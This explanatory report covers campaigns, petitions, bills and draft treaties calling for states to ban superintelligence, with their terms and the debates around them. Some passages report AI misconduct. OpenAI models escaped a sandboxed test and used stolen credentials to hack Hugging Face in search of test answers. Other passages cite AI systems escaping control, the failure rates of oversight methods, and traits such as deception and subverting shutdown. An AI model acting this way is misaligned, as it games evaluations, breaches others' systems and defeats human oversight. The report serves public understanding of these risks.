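# Calls for governments to renounce building superintelligence

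## What it would mean for a state to renounce superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, programming, planning and persuasion. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and lawmakers have asked governments to forbid it, mostly because they doubt that people could control it. Their worries range from the loss of jobs and political freedoms to human extinction.

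This definition follows the preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call that the think tank published on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Institute's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" instead, and its website dates the announcement to March 2026. A machine that beats everyone at most tasks would presumably arrive sooner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that matches people in all areas, and superintelligence is more capable than AGI.

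A state renounces superintelligence when its government declares that it will not build such a system and will not allow anyone to build one on its territory. Both commitments matter because a law that binds companies may not cover government laboratories, and a declaration needs a law behind it to bind companies. The state gives up the option to build a system, not a finished weapon, so foreign inspectors would have nothing to count or watch being destroyed.

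### A pause, a licence and two kinds of ban

People who want governments to act on superintelligence ask for quite different things, and it is easy to run them together.

A pause is a temporary halt to training more powerful AI, usually until rules or safeguards exist. The best-known call for one is a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, for at least six months. A draft U.S. Senate bill (2026) quotes the letter, including its statement that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. The letter's threshold was far below superintelligence.

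Licensing alone would let a company that satisfied the regulator build superintelligence. In his September 2026 *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to make companies guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe, before development and again before release. He separately asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and each round speeds up the next.

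A prohibition is a legal ban on building superintelligence, with or without a way to lift the ban. The signatories of the 2025 Statement want a ban that can be lifted, which differs little from strict licensing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal in the launch announcement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

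In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the US senator called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and, separately, a permanent ban on superintelligence. The bill that followed, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The ban would be permanent only in a limited sense, since a later Congress can repeal any statute.

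### Why governments might fear a rival's project

Campaigners and officials often describe AI as a race, chiefly between the United States and China. Part of the evidence is that companies have publicly said they are building superintelligence. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, a paper by Leahy and Alfour from the campaign group ControlAI, names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and Alibaba in China. Governments also have reasons to compete that do not depend on superintelligence. Armies, hackers and laboratories already use the same chips and models, so a state that falls behind is at a disadvantage now. Recursive self-improvement raises the stakes, because if each round of improvement speeds up the next, a small lead could widen until nobody can close it.

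One fear is of being locked out. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, predicts that the first country or countries to build superintelligence will stop all others from following, by force if necessary, much as the first nuclear powers used non-proliferation treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. On this view, the whole world shares the danger while the benefits stay in the United States or China. This is one person's forecast from a single analogy, but a government that believes it will want either to build superintelligence first or to make sure that nobody builds it.

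Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower the security forces of any state, including the one that built it. On this view, even a friendly rival's project would be dangerous, and winning the race would be worth nothing. Fear of losing control therefore gives a state reason to stop every project, including its own, while fear of being locked out gives it reason to race. Officials can hold both fears at once, and outsiders cannot see how strong each one is, so it is hard to predict how they will respond to another state's restraint. Leahy and Alfour add a risk of escalation. They expect governments to react to suspected projects abroad, and they claim that states have a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence.

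### Moderation, naivety or ploy

If the government of a leading AI power announced that it was renouncing superintelligence, rival governments would have to judge whether it was sincere and whether the policy would last.

If other states judge the renunciation sincere and likely to last, they read it as moderation. Their natural response is to reciprocate, because matching the restraint reduces their security only slightly and ends a race they may not have wanted to run.

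They may instead think the renunciation is sincere but naive, and unlikely to last because the next election might reverse it or the government might panic at the first sign that someone else is ahead. They may then be tempted to continue their own work, recruit the renouncing state's researchers and build a lead before the policy collapses.

The remaining reading is that the announcement is a ploy, and the government plans to continue its work in secret while hoping that others slow down. Officials who believe this will ignore the declaration, carry on with their own programme and spend more on finding out what the other side is really doing. President Trump came close to this attitude in September 2026 when, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026), he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme". However, he was rejecting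 international oversight, and no state had renounced superintelligence.

If Miotti is right that superintelligence would overpower its own maker, a rival that thinks a renunciation naive still gains nothing by building superintelligence. It could, however, exploit a renunciation that also covered less powerful technology. Leahy and Alfour approve of a country banning superintelligence on its own, but they call a one-sided American ban on new data centres a "leap of faith", because computing power and present-day models are what they term precursors, useful in war, science and business, and adversaries would have no reason to give them up in return. A narrower renunciation therefore gives rivals less to exploit, but a state that keeps all its precursors looks, from abroad, very much like one that has renounced nothing.

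### Exit, reciprocity, scope and verification

How a rival reads a renunciation will depend a good deal on its terms, and four kinds of condition recur in the proposals.

An exit condition is what must be true before a ban may be lifted, and small differences in its wording matter. The 2025 Statement requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A later declaration, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, replaces "will" with "can". A convincing demonstration that superintelligence can be built safely might satisfy the later text, whereas the 2025 Statement seems to require confidence in the people who would build it, which is harder to establish.

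A reciprocity condition makes one state's restraint depend on the restraint of others. Leahy and Alfour want international agreements whose provisions take effect only after a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to go first. By contrast, the American bill's ban would apply at home while the United States sought agreements abroad, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

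The scope of a renunciation depends on what counts as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is much wider than the Statement's definition. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model, Astra, that its president said might already qualify as AGI. A ban on systems that match humans could plausibly cover such a model, while a ban on systems that outperform all humans would not. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid. To a rival, a wider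 scope means both a larger sacrifice by the renouncing state and a larger opportunity for itself.

Verification means checking that another state is keeping its commitment. Miotti thinks it is feasible because training and running advanced AI takes so much computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. The data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used free imagery to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. But satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing, and the amount of computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train originally, and that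 an equivalent now costs about $73. Miotti concedes that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

A call can contain some of these conditions and leave out others, as the 2025 Statement does. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition until two conditions are met: scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't mention other states, so a government that adopted it word for word would remain bound even if a rival went ahead, but could lift the ban once its scientists and public agreed. The Statement could also be read as a demand for a worldwide ban, since it addresses no government in particular, but then it doesn't address what happens if a state refuses. It also doesn't specify whose scientists and whose public have to agree. This matters to other governments because, if domestic agreement is enough, the renouncing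 state can release itself without their consent.

### Whether any government has done it

As of the first week of December 2026, no government appears to have renounced superintelligence. The nearest thing is probably the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed that September. It calls for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, and a possible international institution that could enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds, but not for a ban. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader signed it. Six states later signed the declaration in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), alongside companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. That declaration affirms a shared interest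 in "building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available, and does not renounce superintelligence.

Ministers directly faced with calls to renounce superintelligence have declined to do so. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government told lawmakers a bill to ban superintelligence was not the right approach. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Beijing rejected American calls for a slowdown in those terms, although *How China Is Preparing for the Risk of AI Escaping Human Control* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the same dangers.

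Trump has announced that the United States will use "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so American statements that use the term need careful reading. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that the United States and 16 other countries had endorsed "Super Intelligence" for science. That initiative concerned faster discovery, access to computing and research funding, not machines that outperform all humans.

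All evidence on how a rival would react to a renunciation is therefore indirect. It has to come from theory, states that gave up other technologies, surveys and experiments, and governments' responses to calls for a ban.

### Milestones, March 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: An open letter asks AI laboratories to pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Scientists and company heads warn of extinction from AI, in a letter that the 2025 Statement builds on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.
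- 22 October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes the Statement on Superintelligence.
- 25 March 2026: Sanders introduces the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to halt new data centres until safeguards become law.
- 3 September 2026: Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.
- 8 September 2026: Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduces the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament.
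- 11 September 2026: More than 70 British lawmakers ask Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill.
- 14 September 2026: Wilkins reports Beijing's "fear-mongering" reply to American calls for a slowdown.
- 21 September 2026: Twenty-two leaders call for control of the most advanced AI models.
- 22 September 2026: Trump rejects international control of AI at the United Nations.
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveil their bill.
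- 8 October 2026: Secretary of State Marco Rubio has announced a US task force on superintelligence, according to IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: Six states and a group of AI companies sign the Paris declaration.
- 1 December 2026: The two leading American laboratories ask for limits, as reported in Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026).

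## What the public statements ask for and who signed them

The public appeals differ most on what would end the restraint and what other countries would have to do until then. A rival government would probably look at those terms first.

### From a six-month pause to a worldwide halt

The March 2023 letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all key actors. No leading laboratory paused. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* that the letter hurt its own cause, because opponents have since used it to suggest that anyone who worries about advanced AI wants an immediate pause. Mowshowitz prefers the one-sentence warning about extinction from May 2023, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. That warning proposed no policy, which is presumably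 part of why they could sign it.

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that started in 2023, kept the letter's threshold but dropped its time limit. It wants to ban the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which it defines as those with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. AI companies passed that threshold long ago, so in 2026 the proposal would stop almost all work on new leading models, whereas a ban on superintelligence alone might for now stop very little. Training could resume once developers could guarantee safety and the technology was under strong democratic control. PauseAI adds that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case the ban should never end. It also wants governments to consider limiting the publication of training algorithms and even the improvement of chips,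 since otherwise a few thousand dollars might one day be enough to train a superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the most absolute case. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction, whoever built it, so they want a worldwide halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would oblige its parties to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries that don't join.

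MIRI researchers have since expanded the idea into a longer text. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. In the 2025 version, the drafters also address readers who find the book too certain. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and ask how governments should respond even at that level of risk.

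Andrea Miotti of ControlAI has argued for a ban in three essays. *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025), published in TIME, cites the ozone layer as a precedent for countries acting together against a threat to everyone. A June 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion sets out a more detailed plan, in which the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international ban based on "trust but verify". Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. The byline is Miotti's, though some aggregators credit the essay to Francis Fukuyama, whose column the magazine carries. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on 23 September 2026, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

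Other texts from 2026 stop well short of a ban. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They want the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. That autumn, a group of YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them launched Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

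Campaigners disagree about whether one country should go first. Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence without waiting for other countries. PauseAI thinks individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause now, but does not expect any of them to keep pausing for long if others continue. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, go further in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, writing that "pausing unilaterally is no long-term answer". They describe the pause as a means to an end, chosen partly because a movement needs a single clear demand, and would switch to a better means if one appeared. Team Human's organisers want the United States, China and other major nations to slow down together, because anyone who slows down alone is at a disadvantage in the race. Of these campaigners, only Miotti would have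 a state renounce superintelligence and stick to that without knowing what its rivals would do.

### The 2025 Statement and its missing judge

The signatories of the October 2025 Statement call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" with two conditions for lifting it: "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The Statement does not say who would decide whether either condition had been met, and it sets out no panel, threshold or procedure for doing so. "Broad scientific consensus" could mean a survey of AI researchers, a report by national academies or something like the UN's climate panel, and these could easily give different answers. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or a good opinion poll.

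Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, came closest to an answer in a podcast debate (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*) with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark wanted companies to satisfy independent experts with no money at stake, as drug companies must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On public consent, he cited a poll that the Institute had published with the Statement.

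The gaps are deliberate. Tegmark compared the Statement to early calls for a law against child pornography, whose supporters did not first have to settle at what age childhood ends. Public agreement came first and gave experts a reason to work out the definitions. This seems a fair defence of a petition, but if a government copied the conditions into a policy, foreign governments could not tell in advance when the ban might end. The wording is also easy to soften. When the Statement was released, The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* described the first condition as a consensus that superintelligence "can be developed safely".

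### Who signed

The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signatures when the Statement was released on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total above 15,000 that day and at almost 65,000 by the end of the month. In July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō had gathered for the same petition, but the Institute's main website had shown 134,015 a month earlier. The difference may come from how each site counts petitions by partner groups. On the lower figure, support has grown by only about a tenth since the end of October 2025, while on the higher one it has doubled, so claims about momentum warrant caution.

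The range of signatories is more striking than the number. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, signed, as did Stuart Russell and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Institute counted five Nobel laureates at launch and eight by the end of the month. Its count includes Beatrice Fihn, though the Peace Prize went to the anti-nuclear campaign she led. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed alongside Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Hardin also lists Prince Harry and Meghan, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The best-known Chinese signatory is Andrew Yao,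 a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but his signature is little evidence of how the Chinese government views such appeals.

People signed for different reasons. Tegmark, who had spoken to many of the first signatories, said in the debate that Mullen's main concern was loss of control. The admiral saw the overthrow of the government as a security threat, whether by a foreign power or a machine. People from Bannon to Bernie Sanders were more worried that workers would end up on handouts. Religious leaders objected to what they saw as an attempt to build a new god. Team Human's supporters are just as mixed, and one creator wrote that she had signed to protect the environment.

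A signature therefore shows little more than that someone accepts the sentence they signed. Mullen's concern would point towards checking what foreign laboratories were doing, while someone who fears mass unemployment might oppose a superintelligence even if every scientist called it safe. Ball similarly predicted in the debate that many signatories had vaguer worries than Tegmark's and would use a regulator to pursue them. The signatures are even weaker evidence of what a state would do. Nearly all the politicians and officials the Institute highlights, including seven former members of Congress, are out of office. They give up nothing by signing, whereas a government that renounced superintelligence would give up an option its rivals might keep.

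### The conditions signatories added

Several signatories published their own comments, some of which differ considerably from the statement's terms. Russell saw the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, thought that superintelligence must not be released until its developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. The actor Stephen Fry seems to rule out ever lifting the prohibition, since he thinks superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Moore both called superintelligence completely unnecessary. Mowshowitz reads the statement as a narrow request not to build superintelligence under anything like present conditions, which leaves ordinary AI development alone.

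Of the signatories' conditions that could in principle be met, Bengio's is the most demanding. He wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment (goals that diverge from what the developers intended) or malicious use. The Statement itself requires only that the work be safe and controllable, and a system that does exactly what its owner wants is controllable. But a foreign government may fear an obedient superintelligence in its rival's hands more than a disobedient one. Of all the signatories' conditions, Bengio's comes closest to covering that fear, though meeting it would take an extraordinary technical achievement.

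Nobody quoted in the launch announcement mentions China or any other rival. Wolfsthal comes closest, calling advanced AI a common challenge for all of humanity. In a comment that Mowshowitz collected, the technology critic Tristan Harris hoped that the leaders of both the United States and China were listening, and argued that neither side wins if it builds something much smarter than itself that it cannot control. As evidence that the two countries can cooperate, Harris cited an agreement between Xi Jinping and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Their public commitment of November 2024 was only that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it required neither country to give up a capability it had.

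No signatory in either collection made their support conditional on another country's restraint. They may have assumed the ban would be worldwide, or they might accept an American ban regardless. Their comments don't make clear which, so they aren't evidence that hundreds of experts back one country acting alone.

### The case for renouncing superintelligence

The central argument is that nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than its makers. Miotti attributes this to the way engineers build AI. They grow a system by running vast amounts of data through enormous computing power, rather than writing it line by line, and the result is opaque even to them. Miotti quotes Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps three per cent of what goes on inside a model. Testing and guardrails help with known dangers, but research on control is falling behind research on capabilities.

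Tegmark and three graduate students at MIT analysed recursive scalable oversight, a method in which people use AI systems they trust to supervise slightly stronger ones, and then use those to supervise stronger ones still. He said control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. The figure applies to one method under the team's own assumptions, so it cannot show that control is impossible. But the case for a ban requires only that nobody has a method that works now, and Tegmark challenged anyone with a better method to publish it.

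In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, far less capable than a superintelligence, had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nolan reports that they found a previously unknown security flaw, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own. Ball would probably see this as an example of institutions coping, and campaigners would answer that institutions may not get the chance to cope with a superintelligence.

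Ball put the chance that AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people below 1%, perhaps at 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if governments do nothing. Ball said he had seen no persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction, and he expected companies to hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known. Estimates this far apart could lead the two to disagree about a ban even if they agreed on nearly every fact about today's systems.

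A second argument for renouncing superintelligence is that nobody would win a race to build it. Ball objected that slowing down while others do not would greatly harm national security. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which countries can win with AI tools that stay under control. The other is to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which Tegmark called "a suicide race". This distinction matters to anyone who wants a state to renounce superintelligence unilaterally, because under it the state could keep competing in everything else.

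Tegmark also expects China to stay out of the second race, because he thinks the Communist Party would never allow a technology that might overthrow it. He bases this partly on Musk's account of telling senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence, not the party, would end up running the country. By Tegmark's account, China issued its first AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and Chinese regulators were already working on such rules. The broader argument is plausible, but it holds only for leaders who share Tegmark's view of the risk. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 10%, or believes its own engineers are better than everyone else's, may decide the race is worth the risk.

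The remaining argument is about consent, and it would still apply if the safety problem were solved. Anthony Aguirre said at the launch that nobody developing these systems had been asking humanity whether this was acceptable. An AI researcher who signed the Statement wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence is "a strategic goal determined by a privileged few". Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence is weaker. It comes from a poll in which 5% supported the present unregulated development, and a person can reject that without having any view on superintelligence.

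If superintelligence would change life everywhere, voters in one country cannot consent to it for everyone else. PauseAI accepts this and holds that a superintelligence is too powerful for any single company or country to control. On that view, the American public could not authorise an American project. A rival country should find this position more reassuring than a promise that American voters could reverse, but no government has come close to accepting it.

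### Objections and replies

Ball's complaint about lost benefits starts from an imagined model a couple of generations ahead of GPT-5 that has largely solved mathematics, reasons about law and writes code better than any person, and speeds up science by decades. Ball expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it inherently dangerous. A ban broad enough to cover dangerous systems might well cover this one too. Tegmark replied that most of the benefits come from tools people can control, such as self-driving cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought it would be much better to reach superintelligence safely in 20 years than to rush there in three. The disagreement is about whether the most valuable systems will be narrow ones. If the best scientific assistant turns out to be a very capable general system, Tegmark's line between tools and superintelligence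 becomes hard to draw.

One complaint is that the terms are undefined. Ball argued that a law needs a definition and that no one could have written a good one five years earlier. The release of OpenAI's Astra in September 2026 has made this a more practical problem.

Tegmark answered that a law needn't define superintelligence. The FDA makes companies run trials, count the side effects and convince independent experts that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms, with no special rule against drugs that cause missing limbs. Similarly, a company would have to make a quantitative case that its AI would not help terrorists build biological weapons or overthrow the government. Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed over a hundred thousand American babies. The FDA had kept it off the American market, and nearly all the victims were in other countries, so the example supports his argument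 better than he realised.

Ball thought such a regulator would not stay within those limits, because a general technology threatens many established interests, and they would use the regulator to block models that eliminate jobs. Ball also said that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system and had spent little time defending the ban. That seems right, and it affects how other countries would see the Statement, since a government that only licensed superintelligence would not have renounced it.

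The sharpest objection is that the ban would create a dangerous concentration of power. In October 2025, Ball asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He argued that the research would need a "sanctioned venue and institution" under a group of governments that already have armies and police. The Marketing AI Institute quotes his conclusion that this would be "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Ball told Shapira that he feared tyranny more than losing to China. He described a small group controlling the decisive technology, a protected middle class living off its privileges, and a large underclass with little say. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. An official in the country where most of the leading companies are based had thus read a narrow ban as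 a broad one, and a foreign official might do the same.

Mowshowitz objects that Ball and Krishnan leave only two options, building superintelligence as soon as possible or handing unchecked power to a global body. One reply he reports is that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without creating a world authority. Miotti thinks that existing tools of statecraft are enough. PauseAI's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities and builds no weapons. The nuclear comparison also gives Ball's argument a little support, because the non-proliferation treaty left five recognised states with nuclear weapons.

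The argument about a sanctioned project depends heavily on the condition for lifting the ban. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply held that nobody should ever build superintelligence, but the "until proven safe" part worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. A temporary ban, unlike a permanent one, might need a laboratory to test whether it can end, although Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. If the renouncing state ran such a laboratory on its own, its rivals would have good reason to ask whether it had other purposes.

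Other critics think the effort is pointless. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the Statement, called it a well-intentioned but "ultimately futile" attempt to halt technological progress. Da Rui and Fournes reply that this belief is self-fulfilling, since people who are sure the race cannot be stopped do not try to stop it. They accept that a pause would need strong political will in several major powers at once, enough to make staying out unattractive. PauseAI's largest protest, which they call the largest on AI safety so far, drew 300 people in London.

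## What the bills and draft treaties would forbid

Unlike a petition, a law or treaty has to specify who decides when a ban ends. American and British lawmakers have each introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and MIRI researchers have drafted an international agreement. None of the three is in force. The broadest restrictions in the American bill and the MIRI draft apply to AI far weaker than superintelligence.

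### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with a short summary on 3 September 2026 and released the full text, now S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it does not pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

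The sponsors cite a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which, by their account, AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and broke into other companies' computers. They also say they are holding the companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says none of the three has done anything meaningful to back up these commitments.

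The bill would ban superintelligence, ban any system with any of six traits that could lead to it, and pause the training of all AI that uses more than a fixed amount of compute. These restrictions overlap, and a company would have to comply with all of them.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed their main definition in September, from systems that match or surpass people to only those that surpass them. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti also writes of a system that "exceeds" human ability. Some of the criticism, including the most quoted complaints from the day of the announcement, concerns the earlier wording.

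The definition also covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Such a system need not be better than people at most things. One that was very good at hacking and persuasion but poor at everything else might qualify.

The ban on precursors goes much further. The bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, Del Schlangen writes in Reason, and lists six. Schlangen and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five, which are the capacity to:

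- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get around restrictions in order to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors said in their September announcement they meant to ban.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits. The ban covers internal deployment, so a company could not build such a model and keep it for its own staff. The ban on possession might also apply to someone who had downloaded a model with published parameters, including a Chinese one.

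The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations, the same threshold PauseAI uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also uses it, but only to decide which developers have extra duties, such as testing their models and reporting serious incidents. By common estimates, GPT-4 had already passed the threshold in 2023, with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Casar told reporters that the pause would not stop all AI, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs.

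Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

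The pause would end once an agency exists and has written its rules, even if no one has shown that advanced AI is safe. A president could shorten the pause by filling the agency's posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Congress could do the same through the budget. Foreign officials would have to forecast American politics to estimate how long the pause would last.

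Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### Whether the American ban depends on other states

The ban on superintelligence is permanent, and the sponsors' two September summaries do not make it conditional on what other countries do. The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. The sponsors also list coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent its development anywhere in the world. If these efforts failed, the domestic ban would apparently stay in force.

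Casar told reporters that some people, including in the technology industry, had resisted a mandatory U.S. pause without an international agreement. He did not offer to make the pause conditional on one, and he argued that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on limits to AI. On the day of the announcement he also called on social media for an immediate global pause, though his bill could impose a pause only in the United States.

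Other American politicians and campaigners would rather begin with a deal with China. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but did not endorse their ban, and has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. Both proposals would restrict each country less than the bill would restrict the United States, but they would tie each country's restraint to the other's.

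The bill may also not cover the government. According to the sponsors' summary, it would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence. American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government unless Congress makes clear that it does. "Entity" may be broad enough to cover an agency, and the bill could settle the matter with an explicit clause, but neither summary mentions military or intelligence laboratories. To a foreign defence ministry, this could be the most important question about the bill, because a ban that stopped OpenAI but not the Pentagon would look like nationalisation.

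### Would the bans catch systems already in use?

The September summary's wording plausibly covered models already on sale that month. They could write software, translate, and summarise contracts about as well as most people, which arguably matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. This is harder to argue under the bill's wording, which now requires a system to surpass people in most domains.

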